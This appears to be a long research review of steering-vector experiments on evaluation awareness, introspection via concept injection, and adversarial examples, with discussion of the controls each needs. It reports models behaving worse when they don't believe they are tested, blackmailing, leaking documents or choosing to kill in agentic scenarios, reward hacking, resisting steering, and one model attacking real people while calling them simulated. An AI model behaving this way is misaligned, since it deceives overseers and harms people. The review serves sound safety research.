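The control is especially important here because the rate starts at zero, so any perturbation that changes the rate must raise it. The rise fits the prediction about awareness, but the vector could also have caused it by disrupting the model's usual caution in some other way.

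Anthropic repeated the experiment for Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6. *Igor Ivanov's Shortform* quotes the main result from automated audits of Opus 4.6. Suppressing a vector called "Testing vs. Conversation" moderately increased misaligned behaviour and reduced verbalised awareness. The other evaluation vectors and the random controls had much smaller effects on both.

This is better evidence than a comparison with the unsteered model alone, but it has two weaknesses. First, the vector that stood out was the strongest of several, so for a fair comparison it should be compared with the strongest of an equal number of control vectors. Second, if the other vectors also represented evaluation, it is unclear why their effects were small. They may have represented it less well, or the successful vector may also have changed something else.

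The steered Opus 4.6 misbehaved more than the unsteered Opus 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 but less than the unsteered Sonnet 4.5. This gives a sense of scale, but if steering itself causes some misbehaviour, the comparison makes Opus 4.6 look worse relative to the others.

Anthropic concluded, in a passage Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Claude Opus 4.6*, that suppressing evaluation awareness modestly increased some misaligned behaviour, mainly cooperation with harmful system prompts and misuse, and had limited effects elsewhere. Opus 4.6 might therefore help with misuse more often in real use than in tests. But Anthropic also suggests that the model may recognise misuse partly by checking whether a request is a test, in which case it would make the same check with real users. Mowshowitz thinks it should be fairly easy to test which explanation is right.

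Other evidence in the Opus 4.6 card makes the second explanation plausible. Anthropic found that features for test awareness also activated when the model suspected a user of probing its boundaries, or when it got stuck on a problem that seemed impossible. Suppressing such a representation could make the model less suspicious in general, as well as less likely to think it is being tested.

### Did steering reduce awareness or only mentions of it?

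A model may stop writing that it is being tested and still represent the situation as a test. According to Mowshowitz's summary of the Opus 4.6 card, steering reduced verbalised awareness but had little effect on unverbalised awareness.

A later method gave somewhat different results. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a model to describe an activation in words and another to rebuild the activation from the description. They looked for descriptions that mentioned a test. *AI Safety at the Frontier* reports that these appeared more than 5% of the time on 10 of 16 evaluations of Opus 4.6, including seven in which the model never verbalised awareness of being tested. Their frequency changed as predicted when researchers steered the model or made the scenarios more realistic.

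The 5% threshold is just above the 4% rate on ordinary deployment text, so some of the ten cases may be weak. The response to steering is more useful because it suggests that the vectors changed an internal sign of awareness as well as the model's wording. It does not show whether that change caused the misbehaviour.

### The book on the shelf

In 2026, UK AISI's Model Transparency team repeated Anthropic's approach on GLM-5, an open-weight model released that February. In their scenario, the model works as an email agent and has an opportunity to blackmail someone. The team steered all layers at once and tested the model on mathematics and tool use to check that steering had not simply broken it.

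The controls included vectors from pairs of sentences that had nothing to do with evaluation or alignment. The sentences in one pair differed in whether a woman puts a book on the bottom shelf or the top shelf. The vector from this pair reportedly changed the blackmail rate about as much as a vector contrasting evaluation with deployment.

The direction of steering mattered too. Steering towards the bottom shelf usually led to blackmail, while steering towards the top shelf led GLM-5 to write that it was in an evaluation, and it did not blackmail anyone. General damage to the model would tend to have the same effect in both directions, so it can't easily explain the difference.

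A contrast-pair vector is a more demanding control than an isotropic random vector because it comes from real activations and so lies mostly along directions in which activations vary. The real mixtures that Lee and Heimersheim used to judge sparse autoencoder errors have the same property.

Steering every layer can widen the gap. Suppose researchers add a push of length 1 at each of 64 layers. If all the pushes point the same way, they add up to a length of 64. If they are independent random directions, the total is typically about √64 = 8. Vectors from one pair of sentences are likely to be similar in neighbouring layers, because the residual stream carries much of its content forward. A random control that matches their norm at every layer could therefore still deliver a much smaller total push. (The calculation ignores how the layers respond to the pushes.)

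### What the shelf vector undermines

The effect of subtracting an evaluation vector has two parts:

total effect = effect through reduced awareness + effect through other routes

The experiment measures only the total effect of steering. To attribute all of it to reduced awareness, researchers have to assume that steering has little effect in other ways, and controls are supposed to check this assumption. If unrelated vectors can change the blackmail rate as much as the evaluation vector does, a higher rate after steering is not enough to show that awareness had been suppressing blackmail.

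A change in behaviour in the predicted direction is also weak evidence. If an unrelated vector raises the blackmail rate with one sign and lowers it with the other, a vector with an arbitrary sign has about an even chance of matching the prediction. Five independent vectors would all match by chance about 1 time in 32. But vectors for evaluation overlap in meaning and probably point in similar directions, so five of them provide fewer than five independent tests.

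GLM-5's behaviour may still depend on awareness. The shelf vector changed how often the model's outputs mentioned evaluations, so it may have affected the blackmail rate by changing awareness. In that case it was a poor control, and the result would support the idea that awareness affects blackmail. Alternatively, the vector may have directly changed how likely the model was to blackmail, and the change in mentions of evaluations may have been a side effect.

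Researchers could separate these explanations by removing any component of the shelf vector that lies along the evaluation directions and steering again. They could also compare vectors that change an independent measure of awareness by the same amount. If awareness drives the behaviour, those vectors should have similar effects on blackmail, regardless of which sentences they came from.

In the replication, a single vector could also reduce verbalised awareness while lowering the rate of misbehaviour among runs in which the model did not mention a test. This can happen without any change in behaviour, so it does not necessarily contradict the idea that awareness restrains the model. Suppose 80 of 100 runs mention a test and contain no blackmail, while 10 of the other 20 contain blackmail. If steering stops 40 of the 80 runs from mentioning the test but the model still behaves well in them,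 the blackmail rate among runs that don't mention a test falls from 50% (10 of 20) to 17% (10 of 60). The overall rate stays at 10%.

The effects also didn't always grow steadily with steering strength.

The team still thinks Anthropic's experiments are probably detecting real evaluation gaming, but it wants more work before anyone relies on them. That seems reasonable, because the replication shows that unrelated vectors can have large effects in one model and one scenario, while the random controls in the Opus 4.6 audits had much smaller effects than the strongest evaluation vector. How reassuring those controls are depends on how Anthropic made them, since unrelated contrast pairs would be a harder test than isotropic directions.

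In early results, the team also had some success with vectors that changed what GLM-5 took to be the purpose of the evaluation, such as testing safety or testing capability. These worked at least as well as vectors meant to hide the evaluation altogether, and would need the same controls.

### Awareness doesn't always improve behaviour

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, studied a UK AISI cybersecurity evaluation in which Claude Mythos 5 attempted an attack on real people outside the task. In simulated replications, the model often reasoned that its targets were part of the simulation, and gave invalid justifications for this conclusion. This case doesn't fit the usual prediction that a model behaves worse when it no longer thinks it is in a test.

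Reducing the belief that a situation is artificial might therefore improve some behaviour. But the model also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. The stated belief that a situation was artificial may sometimes have been an excuse for the attack and not its cause, which is another reason to be wary of using verbalised awareness to measure what drives behaviour.

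*Do LLMs Comply Differently During Tests?* steered open-source reasoning models towards and away from test awareness and found that the effect on safety behaviour differed between models. A vector's effect in one model is therefore a poor guide to the same method's effect in another.

Researchers can check a steering result by changing the prompt instead. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* found that evaluation awareness in agentic misalignment scenarios depended on how plausible the task was, not on how realistic the rest of the scenario looked. Removing instructions that encouraged models to reflect on their own thinking eliminated awareness even in capable models. If such an edit and a steering vector both reduced awareness and produced the same change in behaviour, it would be harder to attribute that change to a quirk of the vector. The edit can also have side effects,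 but they are unlikely to be the same as the vector's.

### A model with a known answer

Nobody knows how Claude or GLM-5 would behave in a given scenario if it were certain the scenario was real. Tim Hua and colleagues avoided this problem in *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models To Act Like They Are Deployed* (2026) by training a model to behave differently in tests.

They first continued the model's pretraining on documents stating that the model uses Python type hints during evaluation but not during deployment. (Type hints are optional notes in code that specify what kind of data a function expects.) The documents also described a cue that always means the model is being evaluated. Further training then reinforced the use of type hints in evaluations. Afterwards, the model wrote them more often in evaluations than in deployment.

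Steering made the model act as if it were deployed even when the cue was present. Hua and colleagues built the vector from the original model, before any of this training, so it couldn't encode the new association between evaluations and type hints. This rules out one obvious way the vector could have worked without affecting awareness.

The known answer also makes the target more precise, because the steered model here has to match its own behaviour in deployment. Overshooting would be as much of an error as falling short. In the Claude experiments, by contrast, more misbehaviour counts as evidence that steering worked, so a vector that just makes the model behave badly looks like a success.

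Unrelated vectors are still a useful control here, because one that disrupted the model's coding style might also reduce type hints. If the evaluation vector removed type hints and unrelated vectors did not, that would be strong evidence of a specific effect. Even then, the method might work less well on awareness that developed without such explicit training, or on behaviour with higher stakes than coding style.

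*Steering Might Stop Working Soon* raises the further worry that newer models may resist steering. It points out that Llama 3.3 70B, released in December 2024, can already recover from steering. If a model counteracts the vector, unchanged behaviour would be weak evidence about whether it was gaming the test.

### Steering towards an automated grader

In September 2026, another group of researchers changed what Qwen3.6-27B represented about its grader. They built a vector from 270 pairs of prompts. In each pair, one prompt said a script would check the answer, and the other said a person would evaluate it.

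Steering towards the script made the model more willing to kill in one agentic scenario and to leak documents in another. It also made its personality answers less agreeable and more Machiavellian. Steering towards the human grader mostly had the opposite effects. But there were exceptions. For example, steering towards the script slightly improved behaviour in a blackmail scenario. In text-based games, it increased power-seeking and violence but reduced deception and manipulation.

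The researchers interpreted this as a shift in the model's persona. Readers asked whether a general contrast between humans and machines, or even one between top and bottom shelves, would have the same effect. The researchers agreed that they needed such baselines.

One reader then ran a follow-up and noticed that many of the prompts varied two things at once. The script checked whether an answer was correct, while the person judged how good it was. Let M and H stand for a machine and a human grader, and C and Q for correctness and quality. With all four combinations, the original contrast splits into two parts:

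evaluator = ½[(MC − HC) + (MQ − HQ)]

criterion = ½[(MC − MQ) + (HC − HQ)]

evaluator + criterion = MC − HQ

The reader removed what the two directions had in common, then steered with each remainder. The control was a single Gaussian random vector with the same norm as the original. These are the results at strengths of −0.3 and +0.3, where positive values steer towards the machine grader or towards correctness:

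| Vector | Murder | Leaking | Reward-hacking gap | TruthfulQA accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 14% / 84% | 34% / 92% | 5 / 32 | 88.1% / 79.6% |
| Evaluator only | 32% / 74% | 82% / 90% | 8 / 30 | 87.6% / 83.2% |
| Criterion only | 22% / 92% | 38% / 92% | 11 / 16 | 86.3% / 82.5% |
| Gaussian control | 54% / 36% | 94% / 48% | 17 / 14 | 85.3% / 85.7% |

The name "automated grader" is too narrow for the original vector. The part about correctness accounted for nearly all of the vector's effect on leaking, and the part about the grader accounted for little. The reverse was true for reward hacking, where a model exploits the grading rule at the expense of a good answer.

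The Gaussian control had almost no effect on reward hacking or TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods. But reversing its sign changed the leaking rate by 46 percentage points, compared with 58 for the original vector. The rates are all multiples of 2%, which suggests about 50 runs per condition. The standard error would then be about 8 points, too small for chance to explain a difference of 46. A direction with no intended meaning strongly affected the outcome, as the shelf vector did in GLM-5.

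The columns may differ because TruthfulQA has hundreds of questions, while the leaking test repeats one scenario. A random push may help on some TruthfulQA questions and hurt on others, so its effects largely cancel in the average. In the leaking test, any effect the push has on the decision shows up in every run. More runs would measure that effect more precisely but wouldn't show whether it holds in other scenarios.

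The same problem affects the blackmail tests. Willison quotes Anthropic as saying, in its explanation of the Haiku 4.5 results, that the suite consisted of many similar variants of three core scenarios. If an evaluation vector raised misbehaviour across many unrelated scenarios and vectors from unrelated contrast pairs did not, that would be much stronger evidence that awareness was responsible.

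## Detecting injected concepts and the general shift towards yes

Some researchers use steering to test whether a model can report on its own internal state. They add a concept vector to the model's activations and ask the model whether it detects an injected thought. If models can do this, developers can't assume that a model won't notice when they steer it to suppress evaluation awareness. The main evidence is that a steered model says "yes" more often. But steering may make "yes" more likely on any question, so these experiments need control questions as well as control vectors.

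### Lindsey's experiment

Lindsey (2025) introduced this method, called concept injection, in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* and applied it to nine Claude models. Lindsey told each model that a researcher could inject "thoughts" into its activations, then asked whether it detected one and what it was about.

To make a concept vector for a word such as "bread", Lindsey recorded the model's activation at the end of the prompt "Tell me about bread" and subtracted the average activation for other words. Lindsey did this for 50 random words and added each vector to the residual stream at one layer, starting just before the question and continuing throughout the answer. Another Claude model graded the answers, counting a success only if the tested model reported an injected thought before mentioning the concept and then named the concept correctly. Without the rule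 about order, a model could start writing about bread and infer the injection from its own words.

Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 detected injected concepts about 20% of the time at the best injection strength and the best layer, which was about two thirds of the way through the network. In 100 trials without an injection, the models never reported an injected thought.

Concept vectors worked best at strengths of 2 and 4, but random vectors had no effect until they were as long as a concept vector at strength 8. Even then, the model reported a thought in only 9 of 100 trials. Random directions of equal norm are a weak control for steering vectors, so we can't infer much from this gap about whether the concept matters. The nine reports are more informative because they show that a vector with no intended meaning can make the model report a thought. Reversed concept vectors, which also have no obvious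 meaning, worked about as well as the originals at strength 4.

The words the model named for random and reversed vectors followed no discernible pattern. Lindsey suspects the model made them up, but thinks its reports of an injection may still be genuine.

### Guessing and disturbance

A run without an injection shows how often the model reports a thought by guessing, but not how a disturbed model answers yes-or-no questions. The disturbance might push every answer towards "yes" by a similar amount, or it might make the model less sure of everything, so that a firm "no" becomes a hesitant one. It might also make the model more likely to talk about bread, with "yes" as the easiest way to bring it up.

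Lindsey tested the last possibility by telling Opus 4.1 that it could talk about a concept of its choice if it detected nothing. The model still detected 18% of injections in 50 trials, even though it didn't need to say "yes" to talk about the concept.

To test the other two possibilities, Lindsey injected the same vectors while asking unrelated questions to which the model normally answers "no". The model didn't say "yes" more often. However, counting answers can miss a large change in the logits. Suppose the logit for "yes" is 12 below the logit for "no" on a factual question, but only 3 below it on the question about injected thoughts. If an injection raises the logit for "yes" by 4 relative to "no" on both questions, the probability of "yes" goes from 0.0006% to 0.03% on the factual question and from 5% to 73% on the other, so the model would probably change its answer only on the question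 about injected thoughts.

Another of Lindsey's results shows that counting "yes" answers can be misleading. When asked "Are you experiencing anything unusual?" with no explanation of the experiment, Opus 4.1 said yes in 20% of trials without an injection and 42% of trials with one. But only 2 of the 50 answers under injection suggested awareness of the injected concept.

### Asking whether the Earth is flat

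The forum post *Introspection or entropy?* compares logits instead of answers. It describes tests on 14 open models from five families, with 50 concepts, seven layers and five injection strengths. The model had to answer only YES or NO, either to whether it detected an injected thought or to a factual question such as "Is the Earth flat?" The comparison uses

D = logit(YES) − logit(NO)

score = (change in D on the detection question) − (change in D on the factual question)

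A clearly positive score would mean that injection affects the detection question more than an unrelated one. The average score was 0.013, with a 95% confidence interval of −0.138 to 0.163, so on average the injections pushed the answers to both questions towards YES about equally.

Models varied widely around the average. Qwen-1.7B scored 4.14 and Llama-3B scored 3.27, while OLMo-7B scored −2.79 and Qwen-32B scored −2.83. These four scores alone are far enough apart that a confidence interval based on variation between models would extend at least one logit either side of the average. The result therefore shows that an arbitrary open model's detection answer can't be taken at face value, but it doesn't show that every model lacks a specific effect.

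The post attributes the shift to injection making models less certain, which moves D towards zero. Consistent with this, questions that started with a firm "no" moved furthest towards "yes". As a check, the post also reports results for questions whose correct answer is "yes", such as "Is the Earth round?" A general push towards "yes" would make these answers firmer, while a loss of certainty would weaken them. Several models, including Qwen-235B and Gemma-27B, moved towards "no", but Gemma-1B moved towards "yes".

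This test also reversed the detection question to "Was this a control trial?" A model that detects injections should move towards NO on this question more than on the factual one. Mistral-123B did, but Qwen-14B moved strongly towards YES, the answer that means no injection. The post treats these results as noisy and notes that the size and direction of the shifts mostly follow from how firm each answer was at the start.

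Another test checked whether the answers depended on the concept. The model received the vector for "oceans" or for an unrelated word such as "masquerades", and had to say whether it detected a thought about oceans. No model was significantly more likely to answer yes when the concepts matched. This is good evidence that the yes answers don't depend on the concept. It doesn't distinguish a general shift towards yes from crude detection, since a model that could detect only that something was wrong would also fail the test.

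Naming the concept correctly is weaker evidence of detection than it seems in this kind of experiment. The vector is still active while the model writes its answer, so it directly makes "oceans" a likely continuation of "the injected thought is about". The post calls this concept leakage.

### Removing the vector before the question

Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Introspection*, avoided leakage by steering only the first part of a conversation. They added a concept vector to Qwen2.5-Coder-32B's activations while the model processed a fixed opening exchange, then removed the vector before asking about an injection. The injection could then affect the model's answer only through attention to the earlier tokens, whose stored activations it had changed.

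Injection initially raised the probability of "yes" only from 0.2% to 0.3%. But when the prompt included the abstract of Lindsey's paper and a document explaining how a model could access its earlier activations, the probability was 0.8% without an injection and 39.9% with one.

Pearson-Vogel and colleagues asked several kinds of control question to test both simple explanations. A rise from 0.8% to 39.9% could come from adding about 4.4 to D or from shrinking D toward zero by about 91%. The table shows how each change would affect the other questions. The starting values of 0.001% and 99.999% are illustrative, and the calculation ignores answers other than yes and no.

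| Question | "Yes" without injection | If D rises by 4.4 | If D shrinks by 91% | Measured change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Was a concept injected? | 0.8% | 39.9% | 39.9% | +39.1 points |
| No clear answer, e.g. pineapple on pizza | 50% | 98.8% | 50% | at most 8.0 points |
| Obviously no | 0.001% | 0.08% | 27% | under 0.2 points |
| Obviously yes | 99.999% | nearly 100% | 73% | under 0.2 points |

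A constant push towards "yes" would have changed the answers to the ambiguous questions far more than we see in the results. A uniform loss of certainty would have shown up clearly on the obvious questions. The obvious questions alone could not have ruled out a constant push, because a rise from 0.001% to 0.08% is too small to notice. Lindsey's control has the same weakness.

The results are less reassuring for a fourth group of questions, which the model often gets wrong, such as whether snakes have eyelids. Injection changed the probability of "yes" on these questions by up to 25.8 points, and with some prompts it changed these answers more than the answers about injection. So the shift isn't confined to questions about the model's internal state, although it is larger for them under the best prompt. Norm-matched noise had almost no effect, but it is a weak test for the usual reasons.

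The other main result is that the model could recover the injected concept after the vector was removed. The model picked the concept from a numbered list of nine, which the researchers shuffled between trials. They measured success as mutual information, the amount by which the model's choice reduces uncertainty about the injected concept. Perfect identification would give log₂ 9 ≈ 3.17 bits. The best prompt gave 1.66 bits, roughly equivalent to narrowing nine options to three. Programming, death and truth were easy to recover, while cats and bread never were.

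Random disturbance can't produce a result like this, and neither can leakage of the word itself, because the answer is a number. But Pearson-Vogel and colleagues accept that the result may only show that the concept persists in the stored activations. Identification was best under a prompt for which detection was no better than chance, so a model can retain a concept without reporting that it was injected.

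In a comment on *Introspection or entropy?*, one of the Qwen researchers argued that the logits there were noisy because the vector stayed active while the model answered. This is plausible and would explain why the Qwen study found so little change on factual questions. The two experiments also used different prompts, and prompts had a large effect in the Qwen study. Including the document in the prompt helped Qwen2.5-Coder-32B but lowered the accuracy of Llama 3.3 70B from 75.2% to 37.9%, where 50% is chance.

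### How the default "no" gives way

In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied how open models compute the answer, mainly using Gemma 3 27B. They kept the vector active throughout, as in Lindsey's experiment. With several prompts, this model and Qwen3 235B detected a moderate share of injections and never reported one in runs without an injection.

The base version of Gemma, before training as an assistant, reported an injected thought in 42.3% of runs without an injection and about 40% of runs with one. In OLMo 3.1 32B, whose developers published versions from each stage of training, the ability to tell runs with an injection from runs without one first appeared after direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. When Macar and colleagues shuffled which answer counted as preferred, the ability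 almost disappeared.

This pattern fits genuine detection, but it also fits a loss of certainty. If a model already says "yes" about 40% of the time, its D is close to zero, and a disturbance that makes the model less certain can hardly bring it closer. Once training has given the model a firm "no", the same disturbance would visibly increase the share of "yes" answers.

Removing the direction associated with refusals is a better test. In Gemma, this raised detection from 10.8% to 63.8%, while false reports when nothing was injected rose only from 0% to 7.3%. Moving D towards zero can make "yes" as likely as "no" but not more likely, so a rate well above 50% needs another explanation. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues got a similar result with a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model. Its accuracy of 88.6%, averaged over runs with and without an injection, implies that it detected at least 77% of injections.

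Macar and colleagues also tested whether some concept vectors point in a direction that promotes "yes". They split 500 concepts into those Gemma detected often and those it detected rarely, and found the direction between the two groups' averages. Replacing the often-detected concepts' values along this direction with values from the other group reduced detection from 66.1% to 39.0%. Keeping the original values along this direction and swapping the rest of the vector reduced it to 44.4%. The direction therefore matters a lot, but it doesn't fully explain why Gemma detects some concepts more often.

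A further check was to subtract one often-detected concept vector from another and steer with the difference in both directions. If detection depended on a single "yes" direction, at most one of the two could trigger it. Both did in 23.3% of pairs of often-detected concepts, compared with 3.2% of pairs of rarely detected ones.

The proposed circuit has two stages. "Evidence carriers", features in the layers soon after the injection, respond to disturbances in many directions. They suppress later-layer "gate" features, which normally promote the answer "no". The base model doesn't have this circuit.

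Whether the circuit supports introspection depends on how specific the gates are. If they also suppress "yes" when the model is asked whether the Earth is flat, Macar and colleagues have found the mechanism of the general shift towards yes. If the gates act only on questions about the model's own state, the circuit is much stronger evidence that the model detects injected concepts.

### Sensing a disturbance without knowing its source

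The evidence carriers respond more strongly as the disturbance grows. Different concepts activate different carriers, but these converge on the same gates. Naming the concept relies on largely separate mechanisms in later layers. A model built this way could detect the strength of a disturbance while having little information about its cause.

In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) found that models could not reliably distinguish injections from changes to the input text. They concluded that models detect anomalies in general and are not particularly sensitive to their internal state. Similarly, when Pearson-Vogel and colleagues falsely told a model that they had fine-tuned its weights, it detected the supposed fine-tuning about as well as it detected injections that were correctly described.

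Changing the input is a demanding control because an altered input is also unusual, but a model can notice it without introspection. Under this control, the claim that models detect injected thoughts narrows to the claim that they detect something out of place. Singh and colleagues also require the model to represent its own state as such, not merely react to it. Lindsey lists a similar criterion and acknowledges that the Claude experiments don't test it directly.

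Another of Lindsey's experiments gives better evidence that content can matter. Lindsey forced the model to answer with an unrelated word, such as "bread", and then asked whether it had meant to say that. The model normally called the word an accident. When Lindsey injected the vector for "bread" before the forced answer, the model more often accepted the word as its own. Lindsey compared this with no injection and with injecting a different, random concept, and used whichever control produced fewer claims of an accident. Injecting "bread" after the forced answer didn't have a similar effect.

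This control accounts for disturbance, and the question doesn't call for a simple "yes". The effect was largest in Opus 4 and 4.1. The result still doesn't show that the model consulted an earlier intention, because the injection may have made bread seem relevant to the conversation, much as mentioning bread in the text would. The control that Singh and colleagues used would help here too.

### A concept vector depends on the words subtracted from it

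The name "bread vector" leaves out half of how Lindsey made it. Let h(w) be the activation for a word w, and let m_X be the average activation over a contrast set X, the other words. The concept vector is then

v_w = h(w) − m_X

Replacing X with another set Y adds the same vector, m_X − m_Y, to every concept vector. If X is mostly concrete nouns, for example, the vectors for "justice" and "peace" both include a component for abstractness. A model might respond to that shared component, and the researcher would wrongly conclude that the model had detected "justice".

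Some concepts are much easier to detect than others. Opus 4.1 detected abstract nouns best. In Gemma, the direction separating often-detected from rarely detected concepts was nearly the same as the main axis along which the concept vectors varied. One end was associated with words such as "facts" and "knowledge", and the other with "confused" and "ambiguous". Changing the contrast set would move every concept along this axis by the same amount, which could raise or lower all their detection rates.

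Large random contrast sets should have similar averages, so the problem mainly affects small or unbalanced sets. Researchers could check for it by rebuilding the vectors with several contrast sets and repeating the experiment. Comparisons between studies need more care, because Pearson-Vogel and colleagues contrasted "Please talk about" a concept with "Please talk about anything", which subtracts something other than the average of a random set.

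The differences between pairs of concepts that Macar and colleagues tested avoid the problem, provided they didn't rescale the vectors before subtracting:

v_A − v_B = (h(A) − m_X) − (h(B) − m_X) = h(A) − h(B)

The contrast set cancels, so it can't explain why both directions sometimes triggered detection.

### Open and closed models

Replications in open models have had mixed results. *Emergent introspection does not replicate on Llama 3.1 405B* reports a failure in one of the largest open models, which counts against the idea that any large model trained as an assistant can introspect. The post's preferred explanation is that Anthropic's training gives Claude's assistant character an ability that Llama's lacks. But a failure with one prompt is weak evidence about a model. Singh and colleagues also saw no effect in Qwen2.5-72B, while Pearson-Vogel and colleagues got only 55% accuracy from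 the same model without a document and 79% to 94% with any of their documents, including meaningless filler text.

*LLM Introspection* (Shiller, 2026) reviewed a year of this research in December 2026 and repeated existing experiments on a wide range of models. Shiller examined the relationship between accurate answers and models' tendency to deny having mental states, and tested how much of the evidence could be explained without introspection. The results were messy. Shiller concluded that other factors can explain much of the apparent introspection and generally undermine the case for it, at least for anyone who doesn't already expect training to produce introspection.

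The most plausible exceptions to that verdict are closed models such as Claude, but outsiders can't add vectors to their activations. Since similar behaviour in open models has other explanations, Shiller puts the burden on researchers with access to closed models to show that theirs are different. For Claude, they could start by measuring logits on Lindsey's unrelated questions and by removing the vector before asking the model about it.

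## Adversarial examples compared with random noise and with weak attacks

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly to make a classifier get it wrong. Random noise of the same size usually leaves an image classifier's answer unchanged. Simple geometry explains much of this contrast, which surprised many researchers. Researchers also use attacks to test defences. Choosing the wrong comparison did more damage in these tests, where many published defences looked strong only because the attacks were weak.

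To keep an alteration slight, researchers confine it to a norm ball, the set of all inputs within a distance ε of the original image x:

‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε

The distance may be the Euclidean length of the change (ℓ2), the largest change to any single value (ℓ∞), or the number of pixels changed (ℓ0). Pixel values here run from 0 to 1. The most common test uses CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, with an ℓ∞ limit of 8/255, so each of an image's 3,072 values can change by at most about 0.031.

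### Why random noise is a weak comparison

Suppose a classifier chooses between two classes by the sign of a linear score, w·x + b. A perturbation δ changes the score by w·δ. Among all perturbations of Euclidean length ε, the most effective one points straight along w and changes the score by

ε‖w‖

In d dimensions, a random direction typically has a cosine of about 1/√d with w, so a random perturbation of the same length changes the score by only about

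ε‖w‖ / √d

For a linear classifier with d input values, the worst perturbation changes the output √d times as much as a typical random perturbation of equal norm, whatever the weights are. This ratio is about 55 for CIFAR-10 and 388 for a typical ImageNet photograph, which has 150,528 values (224 by 224 pixels in three colours). Comparing the two at equal norm will therefore show a large gap even if the classifier's weights are sensible.

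Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, proved that a similar rule holds for nonlinear classifiers if their decision boundaries, the surfaces where the predicted class changes, are nearly flat. They also studied a mixture of random and worst-case noise by finding the shortest perturbation within a random m-dimensional subspace that changed the class. The theory predicts that this is √(d/m) times as long as the shortest perturbation overall, where d is the number of input dimensions. When m was 1% of d, the predicted ratio was 10, and the average ratios in four neural networks were between 10.4 and 11.0.

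The results vary much more with a single random direction. If the boundary is flat, half of all random directions need a push at least 1.5√d times as long as the shortest one, and directions nearly parallel to the boundary need a far longer one.

The size of the gap also depends on the norm. According to *How many dimensions are required to find an adversarial example?* (2023), the success of a standard attack confined to m dimensions depends on

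ε · (m/d)^(1/q)

where q is 2 for the Euclidean norm and 1 for ℓ∞. Confining the attack to 1% of the dimensions is therefore like dividing ε by 10 under the Euclidean norm and by 100 under ℓ∞. The same formula follows from a simple linear model. Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓ_p and Gaussian noise*, extended the comparison to other kinds of noise, including sparse and correlated noise.

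A nearly flat boundary would produce a gap of about √d, so only a considerably larger gap would suggest that a network's boundary has an unusual shape.

### What errors in noise predict

Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, asked how close the nearest error should be, given how often a classifier fails on noisy images. Suppose every value in an image receives independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ. If the boundary is flat, only the component of the noise perpendicular to it matters, and that component also has standard deviation σ. For a boundary at distance r, the error rate is

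μ = Φ(−r/σ)

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. Solving for r gives

r = −σ · Φ⁻¹(μ)

With σ = 0.1 and an error rate of 1% on noisy images, the boundary is about 0.23 away. This distance doesn't depend on the number of dimensions d, but the typical length of the noise, σ√d, does. It is about 5.5 for CIFAR-10 and about 39 in 150,528 dimensions. A classifier can therefore be right on 99% of noisy images at a distance of 39 and still have an error 0.23 away, about 170 times closer. Even with one error per million noisy images, the boundary would be only 0.48 away.

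To test the formula, Ford and colleagues found the noise level at which a network misclassified 1% of an image's noisy copies. They then searched for the nearest error with projected gradient descent (PGD), a standard attack. PGD repeatedly changes the image in the direction that most increases the network's loss, while keeping it within a set distance of the original. For most CIFAR-10 and ImageNet images, the nearest error was about as far away as a flat boundary would imply.

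Individual images can depart from the prediction. For one ImageNet photograph of a panda, the model classified 0.1% of noisy copies as "miniature poodle" at σ = 0.08, which implies a boundary 0.246 away if the boundary is flat. An attack aimed at that class found an error at 0.189, reasonably close to the prediction, but an attack that allowed any wrong class found one at 0.024. A flat boundary at that distance would put 38% of noisy copies in the new class, so either noise often caused that error too or the boundary there was far from flat.

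Adversarial training, which teaches a network to classify adversarial examples that an attack generates during training, can also change the relationship. The adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network departed most from the prediction, with errors further away than its performance in noise implied. On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, adversarial training made a network more robust to small perturbations without improving its accuracy in noise. Fawzi and colleagues' pictures of decision boundaries show another exception, since the boundaries were nearly flat except where those of different classes met.

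A related result needs no assumption about the boundary. For any classifier with a noise error rate of μ below one half, the median distance from a noisy image to the nearest error is at most −σΦ⁻¹(μ). A flat boundary achieves this maximum, so every other shape with the same error rate puts errors at least as close. The five networks that Ford and colleagues tested were already near the limit. Errors can therefore move further from noisy images only if there are fewer of them. (The theorem doesn't apply to the clean images that attacks usually start from.)

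This reinterpretation explains why small adversarial perturbations exist without assuming that networks have strange pockets of error among correctly classified images. It also explains why adversarial training often improves accuracy in noise, and why training on noisy images gives some protection against attacks. It doesn't make adversarial examples less dangerous or explain why networks fail in noise. Training on noise doesn't remove those failures; for example, one CIFAR-10 network reached 99.9% accuracy on noisy training images but only 77.5% on noisy test images.

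### Defences that hid their gradients

Researchers usually measure a defence by its robust accuracy, the share of test images the classifier still gets right after an attack. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) notes that this number is particularly sensitive to the attack's settings. A weak attack makes it too high, because the attack may miss the worst perturbation within the allowed size limit.

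Most strong attacks follow the gradient, which shows how each pixel affects the loss. A defence can make the gradient useless, for example by rounding pixel values or adding randomness. The attack then fails and the defence appears to work, even though the nearest misclassified input is no further away than before.

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences from one leading conference, all supposed to withstand attackers with full knowledge of the network. Seven of them relied on hidden gradients. With attacks designed to cope with this, Athalye and colleagues defeated six of the seven completely and one partly. Some of the robust accuracies changed as follows:

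| Defence | Reported | Under the stronger attack |
|---|---|---|
| Encoding pixel values in discrete steps | 50% | 0% |
| The same encoding plus adversarial training | 80% | 30% |
| Transforming images before classification | over 60% | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | 32.8% | 0% |
| Moving images towards more typical ones | 46% | 9% |

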